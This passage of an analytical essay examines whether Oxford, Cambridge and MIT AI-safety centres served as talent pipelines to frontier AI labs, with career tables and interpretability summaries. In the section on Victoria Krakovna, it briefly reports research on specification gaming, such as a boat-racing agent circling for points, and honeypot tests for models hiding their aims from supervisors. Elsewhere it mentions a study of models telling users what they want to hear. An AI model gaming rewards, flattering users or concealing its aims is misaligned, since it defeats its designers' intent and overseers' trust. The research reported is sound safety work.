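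Gabriel and Askell both got lab jobs without going through a Cambridge centre. Faisal reports that at least a dozen academic philosophers now work full-time for prominent AI and technology companies. Some of those companies also consult outsiders. Anthropic hosted about 15 Christian leaders for two days of discussions on Claude, according to an April 2026 *Washington Post* report cited by NDTV.

### Professors at DeepMind

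Two better-known academics had joint appointments long before Shevlin. Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London who led CFI's work there, joined DeepMind in 2017 and kept his chair. Zoubin Ghahramani, a professor of information engineering at Cambridge and a deputy director of CFI, became chief scientist at Uber, then moved to Google in 2020 and led its Google Brain team. He became part of DeepMind when Google merged it with Google Brain in 2023.

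Both men were professors years before CFI opened in 2016, so it can hardly have trained them, and it probably gained more from their reputations than they did from its. Counting them as products of the centre would overstate how good a route to DeepMind it was for young researchers.

The table sets them beside other people from the two Cambridge centres whose careers are fairly visible.

| Person | Tie to Cambridge centre | Later or latest known post | Worked at a frontier lab? |
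|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Shevlin | CFI staff since 2017 | DeepMind and CFI | Yes, joint appointment |
| Murray Shanahan | Led CFI's work at Imperial | DeepMind and Imperial | Yes, joint appointment |
| Zoubin Ghahramani | Deputy director of CFI | Uber, Google Brain, then Google DeepMind | Yes, indirect move |
| Jess Whittlestone | CFI researcher | Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank | None known |
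| Haydn Belfield | CSER staff since 2017 | CFI research fellow in January 2026 | None known |
| Shahar Avin | CSER researcher | Unclear | Unknown |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Founding executive director of CSER | Director of a joint CSER and CFI programme | None known |

All three of those who worked at a lab went to Google DeepMind. DeepMind is in London, about an hour from Cambridge by train, so a professor with a part-time university job can work there without moving house. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. Distance may have influenced these moves, but three cases are too few to show that it did.

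### Working with a lab without joining it

Belfield and Avin had plenty of contact with the labs while they were at CSER. With Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, they helped lead the writing of *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, the 2020 report on how developers could let outsiders check their claims. Avin, Belfield, Brundage and others returned to the subject in *Science* the following year. Both Cambridge researchers were able to contribute to OpenAI-led policy work without becoming OpenAI employees.

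Belfield's other work would be useful to a lab's policy team. The University of Oxford's profile of him as a doctoral student, *Haydn Belfield*, lists a paper on how competition law affects cooperation between AI companies, which O'Keefe also studied. His thesis examines why some arms-control agreements succeed and others fail, and what lessons nuclear, biological and cyber weapons offer for regulating AI. The profile gives CSER as his employer.

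He was a research fellow at CFI by January 2026, according to the author notes in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026). His profiles mention no lab job, but universities are often slow to update such pages, so he may have since joined a lab.

### Who stayed at CSER

The Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), also at Cambridge, lists CSER's members in *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*. A copy from November 2025 has 19 names, 17 of which (89 per cent) were still listed in August 2026. Alexandra Klein and Jochem Rietveld had been removed and Kennedy Mbeva added, bringing the total to 18.

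The real figure could be lower. The 2025 copy gives Ó hÉigeartaigh's title as executive director, but according to CSaP's *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, he is a former executive director who led CSER's major research projects until 2020. If his title was out of date, the list may also include people who had left. Even an accurate list wouldn't show who had joined a lab, because someone with a joint appointment like Shevlin's would still be on it.

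The members' research subjects are better evidence of why few people moved from CSER to the labs. Asaf Tzachor works on food security, Charlotte Hammer on health security, Lara Mani on volcanoes and Luke Kemp on how societies collapse. An AI company has little reason to hire a volcano specialist. So the high proportion of CSER researchers who stayed out of the labs doesn't show that those who worked on AI turned the companies down.

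Ó hÉigeartaigh is the clearest example of a researcher who could have gone into industry policy but stayed in academia. He ran CSER again as acting director from 2021 to 2023, while several of Oxford's governance researchers were at OpenAI and DeepMind. He now directs AI: Futures and Responsibility, a programme shared by CSER and CFI, and works with Chinese researchers on AI governance. This collaboration may be easier for a Cambridge academic than for an employee of an American company competing with Chinese ones.

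### From MIT to interpretability teams

Students at MIT could learn interpretability without access to a lab's newest models. Companies such as Meta had released smaller language models that anyone could download, and a researcher can record every number such a model computes as it runs.

Wes Gurnee was a doctoral student at MIT's Operations Research Center when he and Tegmark wrote *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They gave Llama 2, a family of Meta models, the names of tens of thousands of places and recorded the models' internal state for each name. They then looked for a weighted sum of those internal numbers that would give the place's latitude, and another for its longitude:

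latitude ≈ (weight 1 × number 1) + (weight 2 × number 2) + …

They chose the weights using some of the places and tested them on others. The predictions were good enough to draw a recognisable map of the world, and similar weighted sums gave the approximate dates of historical figures and works of art. These sums, called linear probes, show that the model contains the information in a simple form, but not that it uses the information to answer questions.

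By March 2025, Gurnee was at Anthropic, where he was a main author of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a long study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku works internally. He was a close collaborator of Tegmark's group, so a count of only its official members could miss him.

Joshua Engels was a doctoral student in the group and worked with DeepMind researchers before joining them. He co-wrote *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) with Subhash Kantamneni, Tegmark and two members of DeepMind's interpretability team, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each entry, or feature, will stand for something a person can recognise, such as French text or a mention of a bridge.

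The team tested whether these dictionaries helped to detect concepts in 113 sets of examples, including some with very little data or wrong labels. The dictionaries sometimes helped, but adding them to simpler methods did not consistently improve the results. This was disappointing, because universities and labs had both put a lot of effort into the technique. The project also showed Nanda's team how Engels worked before he became a colleague.

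By December 2025 Engels was at Google DeepMind and had co-written *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In it, the team said it was moving from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to working on safety problems where it could measure progress. The most ambitious aim of Tegmark's group is still to guarantee that a system is trustworthy, but DeepMind did not commit to this by hiring his student, Engels.

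The other careers are less clear. Eric Michaud, who did his doctorate with Tegmark, published research in 2025 with people at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. Goodfire is not one of the three frontier labs, so a job there would not count as a move. Kantamneni's later employment is best treated as unknown.

### An MIT paper on the days of the week

Engels, Michaud, Isaac Liao, Gurnee and Tegmark wrote *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). Many interpretability researchers had assumed that a model represents each concept as a direction, with the concept present to a greater or lesser degree. That works well for how formal a sentence is but badly for the days of the week, because a straight line would put Sunday at the far end from Monday, even though Sunday comes just before it.

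A circle solves the problem. If Monday is day 0 and Sunday is day 6, each day has its own angle:

angle = 360° × day ÷ 7

Adding four days means turning four-sevenths of a circle. Starting from Saturday (day 5), that gives 5 + 4 = 9, which is the same point as 9 − 7 = 2, or Wednesday.

The circle needs two coordinates, and they depend on each other. On a circle of radius 1, for instance, a point with a horizontal coordinate of 1 must have a vertical coordinate of 0. Engels and his co-authors called a feature irreducible if no one could split it into simpler features that vary independently or never occur together. They then searched for such features in three steps:

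1. They took the dictionaries that sparse autoencoders had produced for two models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.
2. They grouped dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions, since several entries might describe parts of one shape.
3. They examined the shape each group made and found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year.

Finding a circle doesn't show that a model uses it, and the same was true of Gurnee's map. The team therefore gave the models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. There were 49 questions about days, from seven starting days and seven gaps, and 144 about months. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answered more than half of the day questions correctly and did much better on the months.

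When the researchers moved a model's internal state to another day's position on the circle, the model's answer tended to change to match. This is much stronger evidence than the probe alone, because it links the circle to what the model does. But the team found only a few clear examples, so the paper doesn't show how common such shapes are.

### An Anthropic paper on line breaks

Gurnee was first author of a related paper at Anthropic, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025). A manifold here is a smooth shape such as a circle or a curved line. He and his colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. A person can see the edge of the page, but the model receives text as a sequence of numbered chunks of varying length, without a character count for each.

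The rule it has to learn is:

new line if characters in next word > line width − characters used so far

Suppose that earlier lines were 60 characters wide and the current one has 54, leaving six. The word "cat", with a space before it, takes four and fits. "Elephant" takes nine, so the model should start a new line.

Gurnee and his colleagues found that the model represents the number of characters used so far as a position on a curve that twists through about six dimensions. The twists keep nearby counts distinguishable without a separate dimension for every possible count.

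A second curve represents the width of the line. Attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between positions in the text, rotate the first curve so that it lines up with the second near the end of the line. Different heads respond at different distances from the end, so together they give a better estimate than any one of them. Later in the model, the number of characters left and the length of the next word lie in different dimensions, where a simple boundary separates words that fit from words that don't.

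The team again tested the explanation by changing the model's internal state, and the model's predictions about line breaks changed accordingly. They also found that two "at" signs in a row, which have a special meaning in some computer files, could create a kind of optical illusion by disrupting the attention heads that keep count, making the model misjudge the length of a line.

At MIT, Gurnee had learned to find a shape in a model's internal numbers and test whether moving along it changed the output. At Anthropic, he applied those skills to a model whose internal numbers nobody outside the company could inspect, and he had colleagues who had built tools for tracing how one feature affects another. Although the MIT and Anthropic studies share an author, Anthropic may not have got the idea from MIT. Chris Olah, who worked on the line-break study, had published detailed research on how image-recognition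 networks detect curves years before Gurnee arrived.

Two of the four students who wrote the MIT paper had joined frontier labs by the end of 2025, while Liao was at Carnegie Mellon University. The two moves show how employable these skills were, but one paper is a poor sample of Tegmark's students, and this one is interesting partly because Gurnee went to Anthropic.

### Victoria Krakovna's different route

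Victoria Krakovna co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark and others and joined DeepMind in 2016. She earned her doctorate in statistics at Harvard and was not one of Tegmark's students.

At DeepMind she became known for collecting examples of specification gaming, in which an AI system does what its instructions literally reward instead of what its designers wanted. In one example, a program playing a boat-racing game kept circling to hit the same targets because this scored more points than finishing the race.

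MATS lists her as a research scientist on Google DeepMind's AGI Safety & Alignment team. She now studies whether models might hide their aims from the people supervising them. One method is the honeypot, a test that gives a model an apparent chance to misbehave unnoticed. In 2025 she worked on a set of tests for this kind of stealth with several colleagues, including Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who had come to DeepMind from Oxford.

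## Whether the centres were mainly training pipelines for industry

A few well-documented careers show that people could get from Oxford, Cambridge or MIT to a frontier lab. They don't show that preparing people for lab jobs was the centres' main effect, because any university institute loses some staff to richer employers. Four questions help to separate a training pipeline from a research group whose former members happened to be employable:

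1. What share of former staff and students reached a lab, compared with government, non-profits and universities?
2. Did the centre intend to supply the labs?
3. Would the same people have reached a lab without the centre?
4. Did the centre's research matter apart from the people it trained?

A centre could become a pipeline by accident, so its intentions count for less than what happened to its people.

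### Where people went

There is no reliable count of how many people moved to labs from all the centres combined. The most complete open dataset is the volunteer database AI Watch, whose lists mix salaried researchers with affiliates, advisers and a few celebrities. Its lists for FHI, CSER and CFI contain 126 different people, of whom at least nine, or 7 per cent, later worked at a lab. The true share is probably higher, because nobody has traced the later careers of most of the other 117.

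AI Watch has no list for the MIT groups, so the last row of the table covers six MIT students who wrote a thesis or paper with Max Tegmark. Six people appear on both the Oxford and Cambridge lists.

| Group | People | Later worked at a lab | Minimum share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | 71 | 6 | 8% |
| CSER and CFI | 61 | 3 | 5% |
| Tegmark's student co-authors and advisees | 6 | 2 | 33% |

The six from FHI are Leike, Brundage, Sastry, Saunders, Leung and Dafoe. Paul Christiano and Ryan Carey appear under both FHI and OpenAI, but the lists don't show which came first. Eleven others, including Toby Ord and Robin Hanson, have well-documented careers elsewhere. If everyone except these eleven had joined a lab, the share would be 60 out of 71, or 85 per cent. The share could therefore be anywhere from 8 to 85 per cent, a range too wide to establish whether most of FHI's people went to labs.

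AI Watch misses some moves. It lists Mrinank Sharma at FHI and at none of the labs. But the home page of MATS, a research training programme, features a 2023 paper he led on why language models tell users what they want to hear. Most of his 18 co-authors are on AI Watch's list for Anthropic, so he may well have worked there too.

The FHI list is more useful for comparing labs with non-profits. About two dozen of the 71 people also appear under a non-profit, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Only seven appear under a lab, including two who were never employees. But AI Watch covers organisations concerned with AI safety, so someone who joined an ordinary government department would probably not appear. Sandberg mentions several junior FHI researchers who took temporary government posts to advise on technology policy, but gives no number.

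Small cohorts with known members are a better guide. Eight of the ten research scholars who left in autumn 2020 had public plans. Six of those eight stayed in universities, and none went directly to a lab. Of the nine people photographed at the governance programme's launch, between two and six (22 to 67 per cent) later worked at a lab. AI Watch lists a Tanya Singh at Anthropic, and if she is the administrator who left FHI in 2022, the minimum rises to three (33 per cent). Neither cohort shows a majority going to labs, although a majority of the launch group may have done so.

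The three from Cambridge are Shevlin, Shanahan and Ghahramani, and two of them kept their university posts. AI Watch also lists a Yang Liu under both CSER and OpenAI, but the name is common, so these may be two people. Most people on the Cambridge lists have not been traced, so the upper bound for Cambridge is no more helpful than the one for FHI. The better-documented careers are mainly in universities and policy work.

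At MIT, Gurnee and Engels went to labs, Liao went to another university, and the other three have not been traced. The share who joined labs is therefore between 33 and 83 per cent. Without Gurnee, who was a collaborator but not an official member of Tegmark's group, the range is 20 to 80 per cent. MIT's minimum is the highest of the three universities, but these students are a poor sample because two of them were noticed partly because they joined labs. Even a share above half would not be unusual, since most new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada go into industry.

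### What the centres set out to do

FHI wanted to start neglected fields and then hand them on. Sandberg compares it to a greenhouse, where researchers took an overlooked topic, showed that progress was possible, attracted talented people and, once the topic was established, ended by "setting it free". Bostrom had described something similar in FHI's first progress report in April 2006, four years before DeepMind was founded, writing that FHI would choose questions where new insights would help humanity most.

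FHI's early handovers moved research topics to other parts of Oxford, rather than trained people to AI companies. FHI worked with the insurer Amlin on whether insurers' reliance on the same catastrophe models could cause a crisis, then passed the research to another Oxford institute. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's study of which jobs machines could automate began in a programme linked to FHI and continued elsewhere in the Oxford Martin School.

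FHI sought closer ties with AI engineers. Some engineers doubted that AI safety involved any real science, so FHI's researchers began publishing at AI conferences to convince them. Persuading engineers to take a problem seriously is different from training staff for their employers, although a researcher who was good at persuading them would also become easier to hire. FHI's closing statement lists labs as one of four kinds of place that now work on its topics, and doesn't single them out as the intended destination.

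The clearest training mission emerged after the governance team left Oxford. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its director, Ben Garfinkel, says its job is both to produce analysis for decision-makers in government, industry and civil society and to develop people who can relieve their shortage of expertise. He says the shortage is especially bad in government. GovAI is therefore much closer to a deliberate pipeline than the Oxford programme was, but it aims to develop people for government and civil society as well as industry.

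The Cambridge centres hired postdocs for research projects, many on subjects of little use to an AI lab. CFI also teaches master's students, who can go on to work for any employer. Nothing in either centre's published remit suggests that it set out to staff AI companies.

Tegmark's group is harder to classify because training people for jobs elsewhere is part of what a doctoral group does. Its stated research aims don't favour any employer. People also join the group from training programmes. MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, a version of its home page from earlier in 2026, lists the group among the academic employers of MATS alumni.

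### What a deliberate pipeline looks like

MATS describes itself as a non-profit working to solve the "talent pipeline bottleneck" in alignment and security research. Its fellows usually spend 12 weeks in Berkeley or London on a project with a mentor. They receive a stipend, housing, money for computing and support from a research manager, and most can stay for another 6 to 12 months. The mentors include staff at all three frontier labs, so a fellow may work with a possible future employer from the first week. An FHI research scholar had two years and far more freedom to choose topics, but no direct connection of this kind to a company.

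About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 MATS places in the summer of 2026, according to an internal analysis by MATS. FHI's scholars programme, by comparison, took about ten people a round. MATS first used a language model to reject applicants who clearly fell short, then scored the others on research skill, technical ability and how well they worked with people. About 600 then applied to individual mentors. MATS can repeat this process several times a year.

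GovAI's fellowship is less closely tied to an employer's projects. According to GovAI's *DC Fellowship 2025/26*, fellows choose their own topic and spend two weeks exploring AI policy before settling on a proposal with a supervisor. ERA runs a research fellowship in Cambridge, and Anthropic has its own fellowship.

| Programme | Participants | Latest published destinations |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 631 since late 2021 | 75% in AI alignment, transparency and security; employers include all three labs |
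| GovAI fellowship | 74 in 2025 | GovAI's alumni went to places including Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute |
| ERA | More than 200 | 27 named alumni, none at the three labs |
| Anthropic Fellows | Unknown | More than 40% hired full-time, unconfirmed |

The programmes report their own results, and the destinations in the table don't give the share of alumni who work at the three labs. The internal MATS analysis lists between 50 and 100 per cent of survey respondents at a frontier lab, depending on the cohort. But it also lists at least 83 per cent of every cohort at AI safety organisations. Either the two categories overlap heavily or one of them is wrong, so the lab figures are not a usable count. The share who stay in the field is also uncertain. MATS's figure fell from 80 per cent earlier in 2026, when 527 people had taken part, to 75 per cent, which may be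 partly because the newest fellows haven't found jobs yet.

An older survey shows how much depends on the people who don't reply. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024), 49 per cent of respondents worked on alignment for an organisation and another 29 per cent researched it independently, which makes 78 per cent. But only 46 per cent of alumni answered. The bounds for all alumni are:

lower bound = 0.78 × 0.46 ≈ 36 per cent

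upper bound = 36 + 54 ≈ 90 per cent

The lower bound assumes that nobody who didn't answer the survey worked on alignment, which is far too pessimistic. But people with a job in the field were probably more likely to answer, so 78 per cent is likely to be too high. Three alumni also said they were working on AI capabilities. Two of them had jobs that included training Anthropic's models, so their work there wasn't purely safety research.

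ERA's *Alumni outcomes* lists only alumni who work on reducing risks from frontier AI, so it would leave out anyone who joined a lab to make its models more capable. Of the 27 alumni listed, four are at GovAI and four are at British or American government AI institutes. One of the four listed at GovAI, Claire Dennis, has since moved to Microsoft, according to the same page.

The report about Anthropic's fellowship comes from Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute*, a machine-written page that gives no cohort size. If the report is right, the company hires a large share of its fellows after seeing them work, much as other firms do with interns. According to the same page, the Horizon Institute, which trains people for American technology policy, has placed more than 150 professionals, and over 90 per cent moved into full-time policy or government jobs. That figure is also unconfirmed, but a share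 that large would clearly show where a programme's participants mainly go.

The best outside check is Christopher Clay's analysis, *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*. Clay collected 647 profiles from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS, 118 from GovAI and 84 from ERA. About 80 per cent of the alumni still worked in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. He estimated that another 4.5 per cent, or around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. He did not give a figure for people on those teams, but his other results limit how large it could be:

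alumni in AI safety outside non-profits: less than half of 80 per cent, or under 40 per cent

maximum share at labs: under 40 + 4.5, or under 45 per cent

Even if all the alumni working in AI safety outside the non-profits had joined a lab, fewer than half of all alumni would be at labs. Many of those outside the non-profits must work for governments and universities. Clay used only people who mentioned a fellowship on LinkedIn and had no formal definition of working in AI safety, so these figures are rough. Still, they suggest that fellowships which set out to train people supply the AI safety field as a whole much more than they supply the labs.

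Some fellows also move from one programme to another before finding a job. Clay found that 20 per cent of ERA fellows did a further fellowship, compared with 7 per cent of MATS fellows. If someone attended both programmes before joining a lab, a simple count of later lab employees would include her in the totals for both.

### Whether people needed the centres to reach a lab

A high share of alumni working at labs may reflect good selection as much as good training. A programme that admits people whom DeepMind would have hired anyway will have many alumni there even if they learn nothing. It is also hard to separate selection from training at MATS. Its co-director, Ryan Kidd, argues that without the programme junior researchers would apply for funding, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails. He also accepts that an independent analysis would be better than an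 internal one.

In a 2025 MATS survey, 32 alumni said the programme had helped them by improving their research skills, 30 by strengthening their CV, 24 through professional connections and 21 through a reference from their mentor. A programme can therefore make people easier to hire without making them much better at the job. According to the internal analysis, the survey attracted engaged alumni, and their views of MATS's effect are subjective.

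Comparing applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed out would be a fairer test:

effect of programme ≈ lab share of narrowly accepted applicants − lab share of narrowly rejected applicants

MATS could use its scores to compare people just above and just below the cut-off if it tracked their careers. FHI had about 400 applications for the 19 places in its first two rounds of research scholars, but nobody appears to have published what happened to the rejected applicants. The groups would also be very small. With ten people in each, two extra lab jobs would produce a difference of 20 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

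Without that comparison, the evidence from Oxford consists of a few individual careers. Leike had a doctorate in reinforcement learning before his six months at FHI, so he could probably have joined DeepMind without going there. Leung's career is stronger evidence that FHI trained people for industry, because she wrote her doctoral thesis in its governance programme and helped to build the programme, which gave her a speciality and management experience before OpenAI hired her. Dafoe was already an established political scientist at Yale, but running the programme brought him into regular contact with DeepMind's researchers.

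Newcomers also had fewer ways into the field then. MATS, for example, didn't start until late 2021. FHI probably made more difference to a student who wanted to work on AI governance in 2017 than it would to someone choosing among several fellowships today.

At Cambridge, the question is open only for Shevlin, since Shanahan and Ghahramani were already professors. Shevlin might have found another philosophy post and done the same research there, but CFI gave him nine years to do it when very few companies employed philosophers.

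MIT's doctoral students would have had good prospects in industry whichever AI subject they chose. Tegmark's group probably had more influence on the kind of job its students got than on whether industry hired them. Without their work on interpretability, Gurnee and Engels might still have joined AI companies, but they would have been less obvious recruits for teams that study how models work.

### Research that mattered without the alumni

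If the centres had been mainly training pipelines, most of their value would have gone with the researchers who left. But much of the research at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had no connection with lab jobs. Its closing page lists 61 different key papers, of which 17 (28 per cent) come under AI safety or AI governance. The others cover subjects such as pandemics, ethics and the search for extraterrestrial life. FHI chose the papers itself, and three of them are older than the institute, but the list is still a fair guide to the breadth of its work.

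*Probing the Improbable* (2010), by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, is a good example. It deals with safety arguments that put the risk of a disaster extremely low. Such an argument may contain a mistake, and the chance of a mistake can be much greater than the risk it was supposed to measure:

total risk = (chance argument is sound × risk if sound) + (chance argument is flawed × risk if flawed)

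Suppose physicists calculate that a new particle accelerator has a one in a billion chance of destroying the Earth. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that their argument is flawed, and a one in 10,000 chance of disaster if it is, the risk is at least one in ten million, or 100 times their estimate. These numbers are invented, but the paper applied the same reasoning to real accelerator safety studies and found weaknesses in them, which was useful whether or not any of the centres' researchers later joined a company.

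FHI also influenced policy directly. Its COVID-19 forecasting project reached 10,000 users a day and advised officials from several governments. A British prime minister quoted Ord's book on existential risk, *The Precipice*, at the United Nations. A quotation in a speech is weak evidence that a policy changed, but it shows that FHI's ideas reached governments without going through the labs.

Some of that policy work involved Cambridge. Haydn Belfield of CSER and Jess Whittlestone, who had worked at CFI, co-wrote *Future Proof* (2021), a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, with Ord, Leung and others. A minister mentioned it favourably in a speech. CSER's work on volcanoes and food supplies is also plainly meant for governments and other researchers, whatever its effect on them has been.

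At MIT, the interpretability papers used models that anyone could download, so other researchers could check and extend the results after the students left. The study that found little consistent benefit from sparse autoencoders is useful to anyone deciding whether to spend a year on them, regardless of where Engels works. Tegmark's interest in catastrophic risk is also much older than the labs. In 2005 he and Bostrom published a paper in *Nature* on estimating the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the Earth. The Earth's survival so far is poor evidence that such events are rare, because nobody would be here to notice if one had happened. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put an upper limit on the risk.

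### Arguments for and against the pipeline description

The best argument for calling FHI a pipeline is that its former researchers got important jobs. Leike became head of alignment at OpenAI, Brundage led its policy research, and Dafoe now helps direct frontier strategy at Google DeepMind. On this view, the jobs they took matter more than how many people moved, because a few people in charge of small teams can shape how a whole company approaches safety.

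This is a good reason to think FHI mattered to the labs, but not to think the labs were the main destination for people leaving FHI. The labs also hired most of their staff elsewhere. Of the 363 people AI Watch lists at OpenAI, only five are also on its FHI list, and one of those was a board member. Not everyone who left cut ties with FHI. Sandberg's history includes a photograph of Leike at an AI safety discussion there in January 2018, a year after he went to DeepMind.

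The Cambridge lists include too many people whom no lab would want, which makes the low percentage there much less informative as evidence against the pipeline description. A volcano researcher who stays at CSER isn't evidence that its AI specialists would stay. But counting only people the labs would have hired would almost guarantee a high share. It would be fairer to count everyone who worked on AI at a centre, wherever they went next. The closest available group at Oxford is the people in the launch photograph, and the lower and upper bounds on their share fall on either side of one half.

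FHI also worked a little like a pipeline, whatever Bostrom intended, because its short contracts meant that junior researchers regularly had to look for new jobs, and companies paid more. But the contracts pushed people towards other employers too, and some alumni helped to build new organisations, such as CSER, GovAI and Eleos AI Research. Several of these now train or employ people who might otherwise have joined a company.

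The breadth of FHI's research is the strongest evidence that it was not mainly a pipeline, especially in its early years. FHI did much of its work on enhancement and catastrophic risk before there were labs to hire its researchers. It may have become more like a pipeline in its last seven years, as its governance programme grew and lost several researchers to OpenAI and DeepMind. The research scholars' destinations are evidence against this, but the data cover only ten people and show only where they went on leaving.

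Researchers often stayed at a lab only temporarily, which is another argument against the pipeline view. Of the five governance researchers whose careers are clearest, only Dafoe is still at one, while Leung works in government and Brundage promotes independent audits. The four who left still count towards the share who reached a lab. But OpenAI seems to have prepared some governance researchers for public work as much as Oxford prepared them for OpenAI.

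Compared with MATS and the other fellowships, FHI looks unlike an institution designed to supply companies, because it had small intakes, broad topics and no lab mentors built into its scholars programme. But an institution can be some kind of pipeline even if few of its alumni join labs, since Clay's figures suggest that even deliberate pipelines send most of their alumni to other employers. FHI's training schemes had a similar result on a smaller scale, preparing people for a field in which the labs were prominent employers but far from the only ones.

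## What the moves meant for independent academic alignment research

Research is independent when its funding, employment, access to models and freedom to publish do not depend on the company being studied. Someone who moves from a university to a frontier lab immediately gives up much of that independence. It is harder to tell whether the move also weakens the researchers who stay, because AI safety research has grown so much since the first people left Oxford for DeepMind and OpenAI.

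*Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 34 AI safety papers at ten major research venues in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, a rise from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of all accepted papers. With that much growth, the few people known to have moved from Oxford, Cambridge and MIT can't have made much difference to the number of papers. Their departures could still have mattered if they would otherwise have supervised many students, or if few other people could check what the companies said about their own models.

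### Who publishes alignment research

The most useful comparison of universities with companies comes from Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by staff at five companies (the three frontier labs, Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities, including MIT. A language model picked out the papers on safety and reliability from their titles and abstracts. To avoid counting joint papers twice, the researchers divided each paper among its authors' employers:

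institution's share of a paper = its authors ÷ all authors

The MIT study of sparse autoencoders, for example, had three authors from Tegmark's group and two from DeepMind, so it would count as 0.6 of a paper for MIT and 0.4 for DeepMind. Measured this way, the six universities published 438 safety papers (63 per cent of the total) and the five companies published 255 (37 per cent).

Those percentages apply only to the 11 institutions. Oxford and Cambridge are not among them, and including every other university would raise the academic share a good deal. "Safety and reliability" is also much broader than alignment, since it includes work on bias, privacy and security. Two other counts cover more institutions but measure less precisely who did the work:

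| Count | Period | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strauss and colleagues | January 2020 to March 2025 | Safety papers from 11 institutions, divided among authors | Universities 438, companies 255 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 2019 to 2026 | Safety papers at three AI conferences with any author from the lab | DeepMind 107, OpenAI 74, Anthropic 51 |
| ETO | 2019 to 2024 | English-language safety articles with any author from the institution | Carnegie Mellon 646, MIT 452 |

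The three labs' counts in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 LessWrong post, add up to 232, or about a tenth of the roughly 2,300 safety papers at those conferences. The share of papers with a lab author could be slightly lower, because a paper by people from two labs is counted twice. When the post credits each paper to a single organisation, MATS leads with 48 papers, followed by the Montreal research institute Mila with 46 and DeepMind with 42, according to a copy on the EA Forum. Most of the recent growth came from people with no tie to the organisations and funders that specialise in AI safety.

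The third count is *AI safety*, a page from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). The five institutions with the most articles are Carnegie Mellon, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, MIT and Stanford, and none is a company.

Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. After adjusting for subject, they found that a company paper had roughly a 9 per cent chance of being among the most cited 1 per cent, compared with at most 2 per cent for a university paper. Part of the gap may exist because researchers who use a company's model cite the paper that describes it. Still, it would be hard to argue that universities have most of the influence, even though they published most of the papers.

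### Employment and the loss of supervisors

A university loses more when a supervisor leaves than when a student does. Tegmark's group has four doctoral students. If each takes five years, the group will train eight new researchers in a decade. When a professor leaves for a company, the university loses that training capacity unless it hires another supervisor in the same subject.

Universities have had trouble adding supervisors. MIT Sloan reports that the number of AI research faculty has stayed roughly flat since 2006, while hiring in industry has risen eightfold. But "academia is not hurting for students," the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra says in *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer.

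But few of the people who moved from the centres were supervisors of this kind. Leike was at FHI for only six months, and Gurnee and Engels were students. Shanahan and Ghahramani were professors, but Shanahan kept his chair. Dafoe's departure is the clearest loss, because he directed a group of nine researchers. His programme survived as GovAI, though outside the university.

The larger loss may be that students such as Gurnee and Engels didn't become professors. Nobody can count how many such students would have, and most people with a doctorate never get a permanent academic post. But if companies regularly hire the strongest students in a small field, universities will have fewer good candidates for professorships.

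Lab staff make up for some of the lost teaching by mentoring newcomers through programmes such as MATS. A mentor at Anthropic can teach a student a great deal that a professor without access to its models could not. But the mentor also helps choose the project, and few employees will suggest one that could embarrass their employer.

### Which questions get studied

Researchers who change employers often change subjects too, so a series of departures could leave some questions with hardly anyone to study them. There is some reason to worry about this, because Strauss and colleagues found that the companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias now came almost entirely from universities. Universities published 2.3 papers for every company paper across all generative AI research, and more than six for every company paper on misinformation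 (53 to 8).

The universities' research had gaps too. Only 6 per cent of their papers dealt with high-risk uses and harms such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation, compared with 4 per cent of the companies' papers. Neither group published anything on whether people become addicted to AI systems or form relationships with them. *Whose Safety?* found only 30 papers focused on race among 3,307 safety and ethics papers at four leading machine learning venues. Researchers leaving for companies can't explain all of these omissions.

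Companies can also influence what academics study without hiring them. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability misguided and attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them. Saphra and a colleague gave a simpler explanation of the field's appeal to academics in a 2024 paper: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Tegmark's group is a partial exception because it has kept its most ambitious aim, while DeepMind has scaled back its own.

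### Funding outside the companies

Departures could also reduce university funding if donors believe that the important work has moved elsewhere. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (Sean_o_h on the EA Forum) thinks this has happened. He criticised 80,000 Hours for recommending jobs at the AI companies, arguing that this advice contributed to the "atrophy of the academic AI safety and governance pipeline" and to funders' loss of interest in it. He thinks people who might otherwise have accepted low pay and insecure contracts at a university felt free to join a company instead.

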